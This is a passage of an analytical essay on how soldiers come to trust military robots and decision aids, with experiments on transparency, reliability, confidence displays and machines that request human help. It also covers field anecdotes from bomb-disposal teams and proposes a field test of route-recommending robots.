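The serving soldiers in the table only rated their trust, so none of these results shows soldiers making better decisions. The closest evidence is from military college students, who made better decisions when the robot stated its confidence.

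The features that reduced overtrust most gave people information that changed when the advice was likely to be wrong, such as RoboLeader's reasons and the scouting robot's confidence level. A general explanation of why a detector makes errors was the same for right and wrong answers, and it made people more willing to accept both.

There is less evidence on which designs reduced disuse, partly because some experiments produced little disuse. In the first experiment, people who received no reasons from RoboLeader already accepted 93 percent of its correct proposals, so giving reasons could have raised that figure only slightly. Testing a remedy for disuse requires people who are already rejecting good advice, as the students Dzindolet and colleagues tested were.

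Apologies have the weakest support. They raised some trust ratings but did not change decisions, and their effect on ratings may wear off with repetition. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of four responses (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three errors.

### The case for a better robot

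Some researchers think effort would be better spent on making the robot reliable than on displays. Their main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 29 studies and could use 10 for correlations and 11 for experimental comparisons. They sorted the influences on trust into those of the robot, the person and the environment, and divided the robot's influences into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality and closeness to the person.

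The robot's performance had a correlation of 0.34 with trust, compared with 0.03 for the robot's attributes and 0.09 for characteristics of the person. In the experiments, better performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations, so someone who had used the better robot would give a higher trust rating than someone who had used the worse one about 69 percent of the time. But only two experiments measured the effect of performance. The eight that measured attributes found an effect of 0.47, and the correlations are better evidence that performance matters more, because the two experimental estimates are too imprecise to show it.

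*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), the follow-up by Hancock and colleagues, found significant influences on trust in all three categories, including the human one, for which the first analysis had found little evidence. Kalluri gives its correlations as 0.60 for performance, 0.45 for attributes and 0.22 for human characteristics such as propensity to trust. Kalluri gives the number of studies as 69 in one place and 142 in another. The larger figure is the total over all the categories, so it probably counts some studies more than once. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a later paper by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, also recommends concentrating on the robot's performance.

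These results are weaker evidence about displays than they seem. The 2011 analysis did not treat explanations as a separate influence, so it can't show that reliability matters more than explanation. Nearly all of its studies measured trust by asking people once, after they had used the robot. People who trust a reliable robot more than an unreliable one may still be unable to tell which of the reliable robot's answers are wrong.

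A robot's performance limits what a display can achieve. Hancock and colleagues mention SWORD, an armed robot that the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly. A display that explained those movements might have helped engineers repair the robot, but soldiers would still have been right not to use it.

### The case for showing more

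The argument for transparency is that people can't judge a machine's advice without knowing what it is based on. Williams, Fiore and Jentsch (2022) argue in *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* that people trust a machine more when they can understand and predict what it does. They support this with earlier research rather than an experiment of their own, and add that the machine must also behave consistently.

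The experimental evidence on agent transparency is fairly favourable. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments published between 2000 and January 2021, about half of them military. The benefits depended on the task.

Six of the experiments had people respond to a machine's proposals. Several of these found that transparency made decisions more accurate, and in one, people both accepted more right proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Five had people supervise a machine and step in when necessary, and most of these also found some benefit. In the other six, people only watched the machine, and transparency seldom improved their performance on other tasks. That fits the ASM experiments, where people had no decisions for the extra information to improve.

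Transparency increased workload in only two of the 17 experiments, and the others that reported workload found no change or a decrease. Reactions were faster in some tasks, but decisions were slower in at least one. Situation awareness improved in only some of the nine studies that measured it.

Van de Merwe and colleagues counted the directions of these effects rather than combining their sizes, so a small study counted as much as a large one. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used people without expertise in the task. The review also includes ASM and base-defence experiments like those described earlier, so it isn't wholly independent evidence.

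Rajabiyazdi, who completed a thesis on transparency at the University of Toronto in 2023, combined ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. This result is consistent with the review. If transparency helps people who judge proposals but not people who only watch, the average effect across both kinds of task could easily be too small or too uncertain to detect.

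The evidence that transparency raises trust is weaker in controlled experiments than in uncontrolled observation. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a database of claims taken from published research, includes 103 claims about transparency and trust from uncontrolled observation, of which 94 report an increase. Of the 14 claims from controlled experiments, eight report an increase and six report no effect. Several claims can come from the same paper, so these are not counts of studies.

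The same database describes an experiment by Ha and colleagues in which people explored data with suggestions from software. More transparency did not change their trust. They used more suggestions in the harder task, although the suggestions there were less accurate. They may have relied on the software more because they needed more help, which a trust rating doesn't measure.

### Reliability and explanation in one experiment

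The two sides usually cite different experiments, but *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, one of the Australian studies described earlier, varied both how reliable the aid was (65 or 90 percent) and how transparent its display was.

People trusted the more reliable aid more, giving it an average rating of 3.14, compared with 2.30 for the less reliable one. The gap was more than one standard deviation. Transparency made no significant difference to trust, but it affected speed more than reliability did. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds with the more transparent display and 18 with the less transparent one, while the more reliable aid saved about three seconds. The more transparent display also reduced workload slightly, and reliability did not significantly affect it.

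Each side has good evidence about a different outcome. Designers should make a robot more reliable if they want soldiers to trust it more, and should also consider its display if they want soldiers to judge its advice faster.

In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving reasons for the software's proposals increased correct decisions by roughly as much as raising its reliability from 67 to 89 percent would have without reasons. This estimate assumes that people would have accepted the same shares of right and wrong proposals at the higher reliability.

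The advantage of giving reasons shrinks as the software improves. At 95 percent reliability, people would make about the same number of correct decisions with or without reasons. But out of every five wrong proposals, they would still accept nearly three without reasons and only one with them, so reasons are worth having if a wrong proposal can lead a convoy onto a mine. These figures assume that people would accept the same shares of right and wrong proposals at any level of reliability, which is optimistic because people tend to check a reliable machine less. Reasons also made no significant difference in the second RoboLeader experiment.

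In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send. More transparency improved their accuracy but did not make up for the harm done by the shorter deadline.

The best recent evidence against showing users more about what the software is doing comes from military pilots. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, 24 qualified US Army aviators did four tasks at once while software took over some of them to manage their workload. In half of the sessions, a display showed the software's state and the reasons for its actions. In those sessions, the pilots' workload was higher (p = 0.002), and they understood and predicted events less well. Their trust did not change significantly. The Army researchers recommend plain displays during demanding phases of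 flight, with explanations for training or on request.

This result conflicts with the studies of advice less than it seems to. Explaining a proposed detour helps someone decide whether to accept it. A pilot already handling several tasks may have no decision to make about the software, so its explanations just add to the pilot's reading.

The experiment also compared automation that took over tasks only with the pilot's consent to automation that took over by itself. When their consent was required, pilots understood the situation better, and a combined measure of trust changed significantly (p = 0.002). Measured use of the automation did not differ, but pilots spent less time looking at one of the tasks the automation had taken over. The researchers treat this as better calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since none of the trust measures counted how often pilots caught the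 automation's mistakes.

Rehman's survey, *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026), adds a little support to the argument for accuracy. Rehman asked 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. Their trust was more closely related to how accurate they thought the system was (standardised coefficient 0.49) than to how well they thought they understood it (0.39). Rehman did not check either perception against the systems themselves.

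### Machines that ask for help

In one proposed design, the machine estimates its chance of being right in each case and prompts a person to take over when that chance is low. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, using software that sorted photographs into ten classes, such as ships, birds and trucks.

Image-classification software normally gives each class a probability and reports the highest one as its confidence. That figure can be high even when the answer is wrong, so the researchers trained a second network to predict whether the first one's answer was correct. Each participant worked through 50 photographs with each kind of confidence estimate. In both cases the software was right 80 percent of the time and asked for help, and only the quality of its requests differed.

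The participants had five seconds to decide whether to label the photograph themselves. Eight people took part in the first round. On average, they left 4.75 of the software's 10 errors uncorrected with the ordinary estimate and 2.37 with the trained estimate. Of the 40 photographs that the software had right, they needlessly took over on 9.37 with the ordinary estimate and 4.1 with the trained one. Overtrust and disuse both fell by about half. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as d′, rose from about 0.8 to 2.0. Trust rose by 34 percent, although the software was no more accurate.

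A second round with eight more people also found less overtrust and disuse. With so few participants, the true size of the improvement could be quite different. All 16 were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, where the researchers worked, and all had experience with AI. They could also see clearly whether a photograph showed a ship or a bird, whereas a soldier asked to help a robot with something behind a wall may have less information than the robot.

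The rule for requesting help in the first round also has a weakness. At first, the software asked for help whenever confidence was below 50 percent. Each time a participant ignored a request, the threshold dropped by five points, so the software asked less often. This avoids bothering someone who has good reason to refuse. But a person who trusts the machine too much also ignores requests, and would then receive fewer of them.

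The largest problem is that the estimate can be wrong. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method guarantees its accuracy, especially in situations new to the machine. For example, if the scouting robot's broken camera had been its only sensor, the robot would have reported with high confidence that dangerous buildings were safe.

### Teaching people where a machine fails

Warmsley and colleagues recommend combining self-assessment with training, so that people also learn, before and after a task, what the machine can do. Training could help because their software was right about ships 99 percent of the time but about airplanes only half the time. If a tenth of the photographs showed airplanes, someone who knew of this weakness and labelled every airplane himself would correct about a quarter of the software's errors. He would correct fewer than the participants who answered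 its requests for help, but he would also catch the airplane errors that the software was confident about.

Knowing where a robot fails can be more useful than knowing its overall reliability. Suppose a robot is right 95 percent of the time on open ground and 50 percent of the time in dense brush, and a fifth of a patrol is in brush. Its overall reliability is 86 percent. Suppose also that a soldier would be right 75 percent of the time by himself on either terrain. If he knows only the robot's overall reliability, he does best to follow every recommendation, and he will be right 86 percent of the time. If he knows the robot is less reliable in brush, he can follow it on open ground and use his own judgment in brush, and he will be right 91 percent of the time.

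None of the eight cases tested this fully. Dzindolet and colleagues came closest, but the students in their study had to accept or reject all of the detector's answers together. The Army Research Office has since sponsored *Beyond Predictions* (2025), a study of telling people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses.

A general warning is probably not enough. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received feedback telling them to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve decisions. The feedback did not tell them where mistakes were likely. Training on the conditions in which the system fails would give soldiers that information, provided that the designers have found those conditions and a soldier can recognise them in time.

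## Whether the results carry over to combat

Designers can teach soldiers where a machine fails only if someone has tested it in conditions like those the soldiers will face. Most of the experiments on trust took place in quiet rooms, which limits their external validity (how far their results hold for other people, tasks and settings).

A laboratory result may carry over to combat in part. Suppose fear makes every soldier 20 percentage points more likely to accept a robot's advice. The acceptance rates measured in the laboratory would then be too low for combat, but the display that led to fewer wrong acceptances would still be the better one. The ranking would change only if combat affected users of one display much more than users of the other.

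### Students for soldiers

The table takes one leading experiment, or set of experiments, from each of the eight cases.

| Case | Leading experiment | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Telling friend from foe | Dzindolet and colleagues' slides | Students |
| Target alarms | Chen and Terrence's gunner task | 24 students |
| Autonomous Squad Member | Boyce and colleagues' map display | 45 students |
| Planning software | The two RoboLeader convoy experiments | 120 students and local people |
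| Reconnaissance robot | Wang and colleagues' building searches | 160 online workers |
| Trust repair | The Dutch house search | 65 soldiers and 64 civilians |
| Vehicle crews | The Wingman simulator | 28 West Point cadets |
| Killing and triage | Holbrook and colleagues' drone task | 558 people from a university sample and online |

Only one of the eight studies tested a group of serving soldiers, and those soldiers watched a video. Serving personnel also took part in at least ten of the other studies described so far, usually in small numbers. Kogler, in one of these ten or more studies, and Reiner and colleagues, in another, varied how an aid erred and measured how soldiers shot at or identified figures.

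Military training could lower trust by teaching people to check a machine, or raise it by teaching them to follow procedure without delay. Defense One (2026) reports a study in which West Point cadets were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a chatbot when it was wrong. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and more often looked at the tool's confidence indicators. West Point had made humans and machines its special academic theme for 2024–25, and Defense One suggests that such efforts worked. But West Point selects its cadets competitively, so they might have done better than the public without any teaching.

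The military college students in the building searches did much worse when the machine did not display confidence indicators.

Experience may not protect people from complacency either. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a review from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a simulator test of 25 pilots. When an automatic alert warned of an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, although its other readings were normal. They also missed 55 percent of the automation's other failures, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to detect failures. Shutting the engine down may have been reasonable caution if the aircraft could fly safely without it, so the missed failures are clearer evidence of complacency.

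### Watching for acting

Soldiers who have to act on a robot's advice have less time to check it, which could increase overtrust, but they also find out more often when the advice was wrong, which could reduce overtrust. Konaev and colleagues warn that removing soldiers from some trucks in a convoy would leave each remaining soldier with more sensing and decision-making to do, and a higher workload makes people more likely to miss a machine's mistakes.

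Soldiers in exercises have also relied on robots too little (disuse). According to Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, soldiers in experiments run by DARPA and the Army tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions and restricted their tactics. The same soldier could also rely on a robot too much, because if he insists on steering it himself, he has less attention left to question its sensor data.

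### Scripted robots for real ones

A scripted robot makes the errors its experimenters chose, while a real one also loses its radio link, breaks down and meets things its designers never thought of, all of which should lower trust. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, name three things that set military robots apart from other robots: the intent to harm, pressure to decide faster than the other side, and an opponent trying to make the robot fail.

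An enemy who adapts to a robot can turn soldiers' well-founded trust in it into overtrust without anyone noticing. Suppose that 5 percent of the routes a squad considers contain an ambush, and that the robot misses one ambush in ten and never raises a false alarm. About 0.5 percent of its "clear" reports are wrong. If the enemy then learns to hide from its sensors, so that it misses six ambushes in ten, about 3 percent of its "clear" reports are wrong. A "clear" report is now about six times as likely to be wrong, but the robot still classifies about 97 percent of all routes correctly, compared with 99.5 percent before. Soldiers who judged it by its overall record would see little reason to trust it less. None of the leading experiments included such an enemy.

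A similar difficulty arises with software that keeps learning after the army has issued it. Konaev and colleagues cite Heather Roff and David Danks, who argue that a machine's ability to adapt could undermine trust, because soldiers can't be sure it will behave as it did before.

### An hour for a deployment

A soldier who works with the same robot for months could learn where it fails, or could stop checking it for failures. Konaev and colleagues found studies of training that support each possibility. Familiarity with a system's usual reliability made some people less complacent and others more dependent on the system.

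How much soldiers depend on a robot in combat may vary with how often it is wrong. In the RoboLeader experiments, a third of the proposals were wrong, so checking often found an error. If a fielded robot made 10 recommendations a day and one in 200 was wrong, a soldier who checked everything would find an error about every 20 days. Few people would keep that up, and a tired soldier would probably stop sooner, since he can skip checking without immediate consequences. But fatigue could also lower dependence on a new machine if using it took more effort than doing the job the old way. None of the eight leading experiments ran for days, so they can't show which effect of fatigue is stronger.

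### One operator for a unit

Soldiers pick up habits of trust from their unit and often act on someone else's order. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot missile defence system in Iraq classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused it to fire a few seconds later, killing the pilot.

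Investigators partly blamed the operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Konaev and colleagues point to several causes: the operators were young and junior, they had too little training in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles, they faced an Iraqi threat of chemical attack, and the culture of Army air defence encouraged overtrust. One accident can't show how much each cause mattered, and investigators seldom examine the occasions when trusting the machine turned out well.

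A unit can also lower its members' trust, as may have happened in the crews at Fort Carson, or correct their mistakes. Laboratory results from people working alone don't reflect any of these influences.

### No danger for mortal danger

Fear could make soldiers follow any clear instruction from a machine, or make them unwilling to trust it with their lives. According to CSET's *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, research shows that people generally overtrust a machine's recommendations under high stress. Konaev and colleagues add that this happens even when other signs suggest the machine is wrong.

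By contrast, a 2017 article by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald found that troops trusted crewed aircraft over uncrewed ones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, according to Brookings' *Trust but verify*. Drone operators disputed the finding. It is compatible with the earlier claim, because choosing an aircraft in advance is different from responding to an alert. A soldier might ask for a crewed aircraft before a mission and still obey a machine's warning without question once the shooting starts.

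Danger may affect trained people less while they have work to do. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel, several of whom said they put fear aside until a job was over. One Army sergeant said he concentrated totally on his task during an emergency, but his mind wandered when he sat in the back of a vehicle during an ambush with nothing to do. These accounts rely on memory, and the sample may underrepresent people who cope badly with fear, since they may leave the profession. If the sergeant's experience is common, fear would affect a soldier waiting for a robot's report more than the soldier operating it.

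### What a simulator can do

A simulator lets researchers control a robot's errors and stage failures that are too rare or dangerous to study in the field. If a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, 20 soldiers who each receive 10 recommendations a day would see one such mistake every five days. A simulator can present 50 of these mistakes in an afternoon, whereas collecting them in the field would take about eight months, and some of them might kill people.

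Simulators also let researchers repeat a result across tasks. Giving people information about a particular piece of advice has improved their decisions about convoy routes, unmanned vehicles and building searches, in studies of students, online workers and military college students. Because the effect has held across these tasks and groups, it is more likely to hold in combat.

None of the experiments exposed participants to danger, so repeating them under the same conditions wouldn't show how danger affects the results. Pressure can also change the effect of a display as well as the overall level of acceptance, as a second task did in one of the Australian experiments.

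### Funerals and pressure plates

Bomb-disposal teams have worked with robots for longer than almost anyone else in the military. *Requiem for a War Robot* (González, 2022), an excerpt from a book by the anthropologist Roberto González, describes a funeral that soldiers and Marines at Camp Taji in Iraq held for Boomer, a small remote-controlled robot destroyed by a roadside bomb. They gave it a 21-gun salute, a Bronze Star and a Purple Heart. Another team drew tattoos on a robot that had survived many explosions, and when a bomb destroyed it, each member reportedly took home a tattooed part.

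Other teams hated their robots. A Marine told González about one that accelerated for no reason, steered itself and often drove into a ditch beside a suspected bomb. González's longer account in IEEE Spectrum, *Will Human Soldiers Ever Trust Their Robot Comrades?*, adds that this happened two or three times a week, and each time the Marines had to call out the bomb-disposal team. In the end they drove the robot over a bomb's pressure plate on purpose.

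These stories are about affection and anger, which are not the same as trust. A team can mourn a robot without believing everything its camera shows. However the Marines expressed their distrust of their robot, it was well calibrated because it matched the robot's performance.

It is less clear whether affection changes decisions. Carpenter's interviewees said that the risk of losing a robot did not affect whether they sent it into danger, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*. They were angry at losing an expensive tool, though some also felt a sense of loss. But Carpenter warns in PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* that emotional attachment will affect decision-making. Her interviewees may not have noticed such an effect, or may not have wanted to admit it, and at least one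 soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Nobody seems to have measured how often attachment delays or prevents the use of a robot.

The field record is also a poor test of the laboratory results because the machines are so different. Hepworth and colleagues note that militaries still mainly use robots by remote control. The operator of such a robot has to trust its motors, camera and radio link, but the robot doesn't suggest routes or offer judgments for the operator to accept or reject. Few soldiers have used robots that give advice, so decades of experience with bomb-disposal robots can't confirm or refute the experiments on advice.

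### "Trust engineers" and missing research

González objects to the purpose of the research. He says the Pentagon has already decided to build forces that combine people and robots, and has brought in "trust engineers" to change how soldiers feel about machines. He mentions a 2016 report in which the Defense Science Board, a group of civilian advisers, recommended ways to improve the adoption of autonomous systems without weighing whether the military should have them. He also doubts the promised benefits, noting that a Predator drone is called unmanned but needs at least three people to control it.

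His criticism fits some of the experiments better than others. Boyce and colleagues counted a rise in trust as support for their display, whether or not the robot deserved it. But the RoboLeader researchers counted acceptance of wrong proposals as a failure, and the display that led to the best decisions had the lowest trust ratings. Research like this could give soldiers better reasons to refuse a bad machine.

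Konaev and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that the US military does too little research on trust. A CSET search of budget documents for the 2020 fiscal year found the word "trust" in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3 percent) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8 percent). Konaev told FedScoop that her team had expected to find more. But *Trusted Partners* acknowledges in a footnote that many other descriptions mentioned related qualities, such as reliability or transparency, and a project can also study trust without using the word in its budget entry. The count is therefore better evidence that the military gave priority to machines than that it neglected trust.

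Konaev and colleagues also observe that most research on trust is done in tightly controlled laboratory conditions, and they call for more under operational ones. In *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, RAND expects the Army to draw on civilian experience of working with machines, but only with "substantial contextualization". RAND also notes that soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait.

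The Army replies that soldiers already work with the machines. Major General Ross Coffman said that "soldiers must touch the equipment", and pointed to regular exercises, computer-simulated games and the six weeks that a platoon of robots spent training at Fort Carson. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (2023) argues that repeated experiments in real conditions let operators find a machine's breaking points. This is a good argument for calibration, but contact need not raise trust, and the soldiers at Fort Carson rated their vehicles very low. Breaking Defense reports that one general suggested convincing troops of AI's power by letting it defeat them in exercises. This idea is more doubtful, because losing to a machine would teach them that it can be strong but not when it is wrong.

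Research with soldiers has grown since the CSET count. In 2023, the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six rounds of data collection from the Center's work with soldiers, mainly infantry, in virtual exercises and mock battles between two forces. The researchers were still analysing the data when they published.

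### Teammate, tool or dog

The word "teammate" may lead soldiers to expect too much of robots. Carpenter found that bomb-disposal personnel do not expect of their robots what they expect of one another. Hepworth and colleagues consider mutual trust, a principle of military command, unlikely to apply to machines, because a robot can't return the confidence a commander may have in it.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that soldiers treat an opaque machine as a handler treats a combat dog. A handler can't see why the dog acts as it does, but he knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave, and he is responsible for letting it off the leash. Wood recommends that handlers join a machine's training from the start, try to trick it into failing, and stay involved in its repair and retraining. In his view, familiarity matters more for trust than transparency does.

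Wood keeps the word "teammate", though this proposal may appeal to some people who dislike the word. He rejects "user" and "tool" because someone who thinks of a machine as a hammer won't expect it to act unpredictably. He cites Evans and colleagues (2023) for a more critical view of collaboration with machines. Hepworth and colleagues also keep "teammate", and propose that people command machines by setting goals and limits rather than directing each action.

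The comparison with dogs has weaknesses, several of which Wood lists. An error in networked software could spread to many vehicles at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects one place. Jamming or corrupted training data can mislead a machine, as fear or frenzy can mislead a dog, but perhaps without any outward sign that a handler could learn to read. A software update could change a machine's behavior overnight, so that months of familiarity would mislead its handler. Handlers might also grow too fond of a machine that the army bought to lose in place of a soldier. Wood suggests keeping the same software and moving it between replaceable vehicles, so that losing a vehicle would not mean losing the partner.

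His proposal is a philosophical argument without experimental evidence. The experienced pilots missed more failures, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity alone is enough. An experiment could compare soldiers who spent a week trying to break a robot with soldiers who spent a week using it normally, and measure how often each group accepted the robot's wrong advice.

### A field test of one result

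The first RoboLeader experiment is a good candidate for a field study. In it, giving a reason for each detour cut acceptance of wrong proposals by 35 percentage points, but participants worked alone and the simulation paused while they decided.

The field version could take place in a mock battle, with lasers in place of bullets and soldiers playing the enemy. A robot travels ahead of each squad and proposes routes to the squad leader, who has to decide while the battle continues. On half of the missions, chosen at random, the robot also gives its reason. The exercise controllers, who know where the enemy has laid simulated mines, sometimes give the robot an outdated report so that it recommends a mined route. When they do, they make sure the squad has received a radio message that the leader could use to spot the mistake.

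Researchers would record every acceptance and rejection, along with a trust rating after each mission. If each squad received five wrong proposals with a reason and five without, 32 squads would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the laboratory one. This assumes the benefit varies between squads with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Each squad should also receive about 20 correct proposals, because otherwise a display that made leaders reject everything would look like a success.

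Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years* reports that the Army planned to field the platoon in the 2027 fiscal year. One platoon has too few squads for the full study but could try out the procedure. Units passing through a training centre could then supply the remaining squads.

The robot should make half of its proposals while the squad is under simulated fire, and some after the squad has gone a night without sleep. Simulated fire is not mortal danger, but it would add time pressure, noise and an opponent, which the original experiment lacked. If giving reasons helps only in quiet periods, the robot should explain its routes during planning and keep its messages short in a fight. A firm answer would take several times as many squads, because each comparison would use only part of the data.

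The controllers should tell every squad afterwards which errors they planted, because soldiers who blamed the robot for those errors might later reject good advice from it on a real patrol.
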